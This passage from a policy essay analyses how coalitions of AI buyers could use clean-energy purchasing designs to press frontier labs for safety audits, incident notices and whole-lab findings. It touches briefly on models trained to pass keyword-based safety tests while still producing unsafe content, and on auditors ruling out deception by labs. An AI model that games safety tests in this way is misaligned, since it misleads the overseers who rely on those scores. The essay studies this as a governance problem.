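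Some of these companies might have accepted such terms without any pressure. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. The January order mattered most for a lab that wanted to keep its restrictions, because that lab had to choose between them and the contract. On this evidence, the Pentagon got the terms it wanted mainly by switching suppliers, and it did not make Anthropic drop its last two bans.

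Just Security had urged the labs to refuse together, since there are only a few leading models and the Pentagon would have had no alternative. But each lab could gain by breaking ranks, and several quickly did so. A formal agreement among rivals to refuse a customer would also have carried much of the same legal risk as a boycott.

A coalition of customers that wants stricter limits could face the same problem. If it had required its labs to keep Anthropic's two bans in every contract, by May it would have had to decide whether OpenAI's safety layer met that rule. Google's "any lawful government purpose" wording probably would not have. The coalition's members might then have had Anthropic as their only leading supplier, and little leverage over it.

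## Which design features would carry over to AI safety commitments

A coalition has little bargaining power if only one lab can meet its rule. Its members would do better to ask for something that several labs could do but have not yet done. Parts of the clean-energy rules would work for this with small changes, but other parts work only because electricity is metered.

### Asking only for new measures

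Certificates from old plants changed little in the electricity models, even when buyers matched them to their use hour by hour. Labs have already made so many promises that AI buyers could easily repeat the mistake by asking for one of them. A coalition that asked for outside auditors in January 2027 would get nothing new from the six companies that agreed to appoint one by the end of December. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the US government test their powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies that signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

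RE100 can apply its age limit because every power plant has an opening date. Safety measures have no equivalent, but the laws and promises that require them are dated. On a fixed day each year, a coalition could list every law and published promise that applies to each lab, and give credit only for measures beyond that list. The six companies have set no date for their auditors to finish, so a commitment to "publish the auditor's findings by 30 June 2027" would count as new.

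A duty to tell customers about safety incidents would also count. *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI* (Mills, 2026) quotes an adviser to America's AI Deployer Council who says AI companies have to report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that use their models. The council, a group of seven large companies including FedEx, JPMorgan Chase and Pfizer, formed in November 2026. It wants a say in government policy rather than shared purchasing terms.

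The newness rule needs to change for AI. An old dam keeps running whether or not anybody buys its certificates, but an old safety practice costs money every year, and a lab can drop it. Labs should therefore have to keep their existing practices to qualify, but earn credit only for new ones. That credit should expire after a year or two, since RE100's 15-year limit would be far too long in a field that changes this fast.

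### Evidence for each model

Hourly matching exposes shortfalls that a yearly total hides. The equivalent for a lab is outside evidence for each model version, in place of one yearly report on the company:

evidence score = use of tested versions / use of all versions

Suppose a lab releases ten versions in a year and outside assessors test eight. The lab can truthfully report that outside assessors tested 80% of its models. But if customers did 60% of their work on the two untested versions, the evidence score, meaning the share of work done on tested versions, is only 40%.

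Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) support the same idea in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing labs. They warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because labs keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when those stop holding. Auditors would look again after a new release or a serious incident, and automated checks would cover the smaller changes in between. This compromise is sensible because a full audit of every small update would probably be as wasteful as the last few percent of hourly matching, which cost the most.

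### Covering the whole lab

A utility can sell wind power to one customer and coal power to the rest. Energy buyers mostly accepted this, because a renewable energy certificate describes one plant's output, not the supplier's conduct. A lab could similarly sell businesses a carefully tested product while using a riskier model for its own research. AI buyers should ask for commitments that also cover internal models, since a model can cause harm before any customer uses it.

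Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine how the company makes safety decisions, how well it protects its information and what it does with models it has not released. They describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best assessments done today. The second gives auditors more non-public information, so they rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

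The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading labs and says the top two are not yet feasible. Some of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and would gain from more demand for audits. Even so, its account suggests buyers shouldn't ask for proof that a lab is honest, because nobody can supply it yet.

### What a coalition loses without a meter

A megawatt-hour is the same amount of electricity wherever it is generated, so buyers can add megawatt-hours up, trade them and compare their prices. AI safety has no such unit, so a lab that passes two outside tests is not twice as safe as a lab that passes one, and a target of "100% safe AI by 2030" would mean nothing. Buyers also can't work out which measure gives the most safety per dollar, as researchers do when they compare the cost of avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide.

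The lack of a unit for safety does prevent a company from covering its use of a poorly tested model by buying surplus safety from another lab, the way German suppliers covered their sales with Norwegian hydropower.

Computing power is the closest equivalent AI has to metered electricity. Brundage and colleagues suggest accounting for how a lab uses its chips, so that auditors know how much computing remains unexplained. If a lab can show what it did with 97% of its capacity, any model it trained in secret used at most 3%. That would limit the size of any hidden model, but it wouldn't show whether the known models are safe. Methods for proving how a lab used its chips also need more work before auditors could rely on them.

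Test scores make a poor unit for safety commitments because labs can train models to score well without making them safer. *Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024) gives the example of a test that checks whether a model avoids certain keywords. Developers could train the model to avoid those words, and it could still produce unsafe content in other ways. Buyers can use scores to reject a weak model, but a high score should not be enough to qualify a lab.

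### What a buyer may claim

An electricity buyer retires a certificate so that nobody else can claim the same megawatt-hour. Safety evidence doesn't get used up this way. If an outside assessor tests a model, every customer can truthfully say it was tested.

The single-use rule still makes sense for claims about causing a change. If a lab starts publishing its audits after three groups request it, each group may claim to have caused the change. An independent register could record each measure with the lab, model version, date and assessor, and any groups that asked for it beforehand. The three groups would then have to share the credit. Someone would also need to check the entries, and the GovAI Coalition's public registry mostly lacks such checks.

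Companies should therefore publish separate statements about purchases and effects. A purchase statement might say "72% of our AI spending went to labs with current outside findings", which readers can check against invoices and the register. An effect statement might say "we asked for incident notices in March, and the lab introduced them in September". Such statements will always be partly guesswork, because a lab has good reason to tell an important customer that the customer's request made the difference. In climate accounting, mixing the two led many readers to mistake certificate purchases for emissions cuts.

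### Dates and contracts

RE100's early targets were so distant that members could have put off nearly all their purchases for decades. AI commitments need deadlines of weeks or months, like those now in the White House accord.

Buyers can also act much faster in AI than they could in electricity. A company that signs a 15-year PPA is locked into it, and the GHG Protocol had to plan for such contracts when it proposed stricter rules. AI spending grows so quickly that old contracts soon make up a small share of it. By autumn 2026, Anthropic's customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. If one of them went from $10 million to $90 million, a rule that applied only to new spending would cover 89% of its bill.

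Long contracts were the most useful feature of renewable energy deals, but they would carry over poorly to AI labs, which don't need them to raise money. They also prevent customers from threatening to leave. Buyers should prefer short contracts, or long ones that let them leave if the lab's safety evidence goes out of date.

The organisations that assess labs look more like wind developers, because they need steady income to hire specialists. Critics already say that METR has too few staff. If 50 companies that each spend $10 million a year on AI added 1% for independent assessment and signed up for five years, the assessors would receive $5 million a year, whichever lab was popular. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a similar pool that labs would pay into, so that no assessor depends on the company it assesses.

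### Orders for safety tools that don't exist yet

An advance market commitment could pay for safety work that nobody sells today. *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* credits the promise to buy pneumococcal vaccines with speeding up their development and distribution by around five years. That promise had a big advantage over a similar one for AI safety, because funders could specify a vaccine and count the doses.

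Rehse, Valet and Walter propose a similar scheme for the European Union, which would set safety milestones, such as a certain level of factual accuracy, and pay a fixed reward to the first developer to reach each one. To find the right amount, officials would ask each developer what the smallest reward it would accept is and how much it would pay for AI chips. They would then offer each developer chips at the price named by another developer that had asked for a similar reward. A developer that exaggerated its costs would probably be matched with one that valued chips more highly, and so get a bad offer. Rehse and colleagues acknowledge that developers might misunderstand the scheme or collude to push up rewards.

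Paying only the first to finish could also discourage anyone who expects to come second. The US government avoided this in 2020 by guaranteeing orders to COVID-19 vaccine companies even if a rival finished first.

Most rewards would be too small to matter much to the leading labs. A $50 million prize equals about six and a half hours of Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026. Buyers would probably achieve more by ordering tools that assessors lack, such as an efficient way to test a large model without exposing its weights to the tester. Smaller companies and universities could compete to build these tools. Buyers would pay only if the tool worked, as with Frontier's main contracts.

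### Small buyers and the people who write the rules

The GHG Protocol intended to exempt most organisations from hourly matching, and an AI coalition could likewise exempt most customers while covering most of the revenue. At Anthropic, exempting customers that spend less than $100,000 a year would leave out some 40 million of them but keep about three-quarters of the revenue. Small companies, which can't commission audits, can still look up their supplier in a register.

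An independent rule-setter is harder to find. GHG Protocol takes money from companies that use its rules, and most companies that rated its stricter electricity proposal opposed it. AI buyers would be similarly tempted to choose a rule they already meet.

Labs and governments have interests too. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the US government's voluntary framework for testing advanced models, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The government says it is also talking to many other companies. A government that buys AI for its armed forces is both a customer and an overseer of AI companies. Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the accord's deadlines, Stan reports.

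A credible board would have no members from labs, their investors or companies that resell their models. That would exclude Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which include some of the most experienced clean-energy buyers. Brundage and colleagues add useful safeguards for auditors. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that labs can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

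### Many members or strict ones

In electricity, each buyer adds to the total effect, so losing members reduces it. Christian and Steinsultz estimate that in the United States, 90% hourly matching costs 2.0 times as much as annual matching, and 100% costs 4.1 times as much. In their model, full hourly matching stops being the better rule once a 10% price increase cuts demand by about 2%. If demand kept falling at that rate until the price reached 4.1 times its original level, the rule would lose about a quarter of its buyers, which is enough to cancel its advantage.

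A lab's decision works differently because the lab adopts a measure once, for everybody. Extra members add nothing after it agrees, and a coalition too weak to persuade it achieves nothing at all. The pressure on the lab is:

members × yearly spending per member × effect per dollar

The effect per dollar, which comes from the earlier condition for when a lab gains by conceding, is the lab profit that each dollar of spending puts at risk. Suppose a public and specific promise raises the chance that a strict coalition's members leave after a refusal by 10 percentage points, while a vague pledge raises it by only 1 point for a broad coalition's members. With the earlier 85% margin, two-year loss and one-fifth replacement, each dollar spent by the strict coalition's members puts 13.6 cents of profit at risk, compared with 1.36 cents for the broad coalition's.

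| | Strict coalition | Broad coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 50 | 500 |
| Yearly spending per member | $10 million | $2 million |
| Total yearly spending | $500 million | $1 billion |
| Pressure if the lab replaces 20% of lost sales | $68 million | $13.6 million |
| Pressure if the lab replaces 90% of lost sales | $8.5 million | $1.7 million |

If the lab has spare computers, the strict coalition wins outside testing that costs $20 million. The broad one fails, although it has ten times as many members and they spend twice as much in total. Under these assumptions, the strict coalition exerts more pressure as long as its members spend more than $100 million, a tenth of what the broad coalition's members spend. It needs about $147 million in spending to win the testing, so it could lose 35 of its 50 members and still succeed. The broad coalition would need 736 members to win the same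 testing.

If the lab is short of computing capacity, the strict coalition would need 118 members, nearly half of the roughly 250 customers that spend more than $10 million a year with Anthropic. The coalition also puts less pressure on each lab if its members use different ones. An even split among three labs would put $22.7 million of pressure on each, which is barely enough.

A broad coalition is good at winning requests that cost a lab little. It could win incident notices that cost a lab $1 million, even when the lab has customers waiting. Neither a broad coalition nor a smaller, more committed one could win a month's delay to a new model, which would cost Anthropic around $240 million. A buyer group might therefore ask all its members to support the low-cost measures and reserve the expensive ones for a smaller group that would actually take its business elsewhere.

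The 10% is the least well-supported number here, because nobody has measured how likely a company is to change AI suppliers over a safety pledge. Evidence from Climate Action 100+ suggests that a coalition's size doesn't predict its influence well, since companies generally did not respond more strongly when the coalition's members held more of their shares.

### A specimen commitment

A strict coalition's pledge might read as follows.

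1. Each member will ask every lab it buys from to adopt at least one safety measure a year that neither the law nor the lab's own promises required on 1 January, and to keep the measures it already has.
2. Each member will rely on an outside assessor's findings only for the model version they cover. Findings lapse after a major change to the model or a serious incident.
3. Each member will ask for findings on the whole lab, including models it uses only internally and its protection of model weights.
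4. Each member will set its own yearly targets for the share of its AI spending that goes to labs with current findings, and will publish its results. A member that spends less than $1 million a year need only name the labs it uses.
5. Each member will keep the right to end any new contract on 90 days' notice if the lab's findings lapse.
6. Each member will report what it bought separately from what it believes its requests changed.
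7. A board that includes no labs, lab investors or resellers will keep the list of measures and a public register of findings, and will publish its votes.
8. Each member will choose its suppliers and negotiate its contracts alone. Members will not share prices or buying plans, and any company may join or leave.

The first clause should stop labs from relabelling existing practices as new ones. For example, a lab that already gives a reviewer access to its offices can't offer that access as this year's measure. But the clause can't stop a lab from keeping quiet about an audit it has already planned, then presenting it as a response to the coalition. This is the old problem of additionality, and the separate statements in the sixth clause only limit what members can claim about it.

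Displacement could occur inside a lab or between labs. A lab might move staff from monitoring its own models to preparing for audits, adding one safety measure but weakening another. Assessors with access to the whole lab would have a fair chance of noticing this if they compared its staffing and computing use from year to year.

Customers might just swap labs. Suppose coalition members move $500 million of business to a lab with current findings, and that lab has no spare computing capacity. It turns away other customers, who go to the lab the members left. The members then report excellent figures although neither lab has changed anything, much as a German factory and a Norwegian dam can exchange claims to renewable power. Demanding a new safety measure every year helps, because even the favoured lab has to improve.

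Members will be most tempted to leave when a lab without findings releases a much better model. The pledge has no fine for leaving, and members can lower their own targets, as RE100 members can change their target year. The coalition can survive many departures if the lab has spare computing capacity, but very few if it doesn't. Assessors should be funded through signed contracts, because carbon-removal developers found that Microsoft's signed orders were more reliable than the orders they expected.

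Competition law is the hardest test for these design features. Open membership, free choice of supplier and a ban on sharing prices fit the European Commission's guidelines fairly well. In the United States, a court could still see the register as a list of labs to avoid, like the timber retailers' list in 1914. The register should therefore record findings without ranking labs, and nobody should send members the names of labs that fall short.

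This caution weakens the threat. If members who decide alone are only 3% more likely to leave, the pressure from the 50 companies falls from $68 million to $20.4 million, just enough for the $20 million test. The coalition would be most persuasive if its members agreed to leave together, but the law is most likely to forbid that kind of agreement.

### Safety as marketing, and buyers who want fewer limits

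Sceptics can point out that safety pledges are good advertising. Kuehnert and colleagues found that none of the suppliers that reported test results to the GovAI Coalition had used a publicly available dataset. When asked about responsible AI, many suppliers left the answer blank, gave broken links or said that their procedures were still "in progress". Buyers could also use a pledge as advertising. The AI Deployer Council also wants to make a stronger case to the public for AI's benefits, so it might not welcome an embarrassing audit.

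The specimen pledge makes this harder by counting only outside findings, much as RE100 has begun publishing only the figures it recognises. A member could still advertise its membership and say little about its results. But if labs had to produce new evidence, the pledge would have some effect whatever the members' motives.

A more serious objection is that buyers often want fewer limits on AI. The Pentagon did, and ordinary companies have milder reasons of their own. The Deployer Council's adviser told Mills that suddenly shutting down a model over a safety problem could create new risks for companies that had built it into critical systems. This worry is reasonable, but it sets customers against one of the strongest safety measures a lab has. A coalition could respond by asking labs for a tested plan to move customers to an older model, which would give labs less reason to hesitate before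 shutting down a dangerous one.

Public buyers don't always ask for safety either. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) examines the US government's purchasing rules, which forbid suppliers from intentionally building partisan judgements into their models unless users ask for them or can readily see them. The rules make it optional for developers to disclose the standing instructions they give a model. A safety coalition doesn't need to represent every buyer, but it would struggle if larger customers kept asking for the opposite.

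### Law, public purchasing and insurance

The strongest alternative to a buyer coalition is a law. One study linked government support to new renewable capacity in Europe but found no clear effect of consumer demand. A law also applies to labs that barely need customers. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritise selling to businesses or even releasing its models. A law would also make competitors of the coalition's members pay their share.

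*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses an economic model to explain why a lab's customers may get too little safety even if they want it. In the model, a lab decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates a fee with each of several competing companies. The companies bear the cost of accidents, such as a chatbot giving their customers bad legal advice. The lab may spend too little because its safety work benefits all the companies, but its fees capture only part of that benefit.

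For example, ten companies might each lose $5 million a year to accidents that the lab could halve by spending $20 million. Together they would save $25 million. If the lab could recover only half of that in higher fees, it would lose $7.5 million on the work. A coalition could offer it another $8 million, and the companies would still be $4.5 million better off.

In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum also raises safety spending, but a strict one lowers profits and could drive the lab out of the market. The model covers ordinary errors but not catastrophes, which would mostly harm people who are not customers. It therefore supports joint payments for a more reliable product more strongly than buyer pledges against the gravest risks.

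American buyers can't yet rely on a strong federal law instead of a pledge. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House accord is limited to self-regulation. Pledges could delay legislation by giving politicians a reason to wait, but pledges and laws can also work together. In the model of the American West, emissions matching cut emissions in both regions once a law required more clean power than the market would build. A legal minimum for labs would help AI buyers in a similar way, because they could see what the law already required and ask for more.

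Public purchasing requirements are stronger than a pledge but weaker than a law, because they bind only labs that sell to governments. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits before buying AI for areas such as health and defence, with stronger requirements where the stakes are higher. Tomei and colleagues describe how the Pentagon already does this for suppliers' cybersecurity, with three levels of duties and compulsory checks. Royall proposes that American cities put shared test standards into the joint contracts they already use, so that a supplier that passed once could sell to many cities.

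Insurance could also push labs towards safety, because an insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to inspect its customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) compares two ways of making insurance compulsory. One would require many AI companies to buy about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. Trout expects this to achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it, and the largest companies would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. The other would require only the few leading developers to insure against specific catastrophes, for at least $2 billion, and would ban self-insurance.

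Trout prefers the narrow version and points to nuclear power, where a specialised American insurer's engineers inspect the plants and help set each premium. He works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research. From conversations with insurers, he expects them to charge 6–10% of the sum insured for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, and mostly to refuse cover much beyond $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost a lab $120 million to $200 million a year. Labs might pay less if they formed a jointly owned insurer, as nuclear operators did. The strict coalition's $68 million of pressure would not be enough to get a lab to buy such cover, so a government would probably have to require it.
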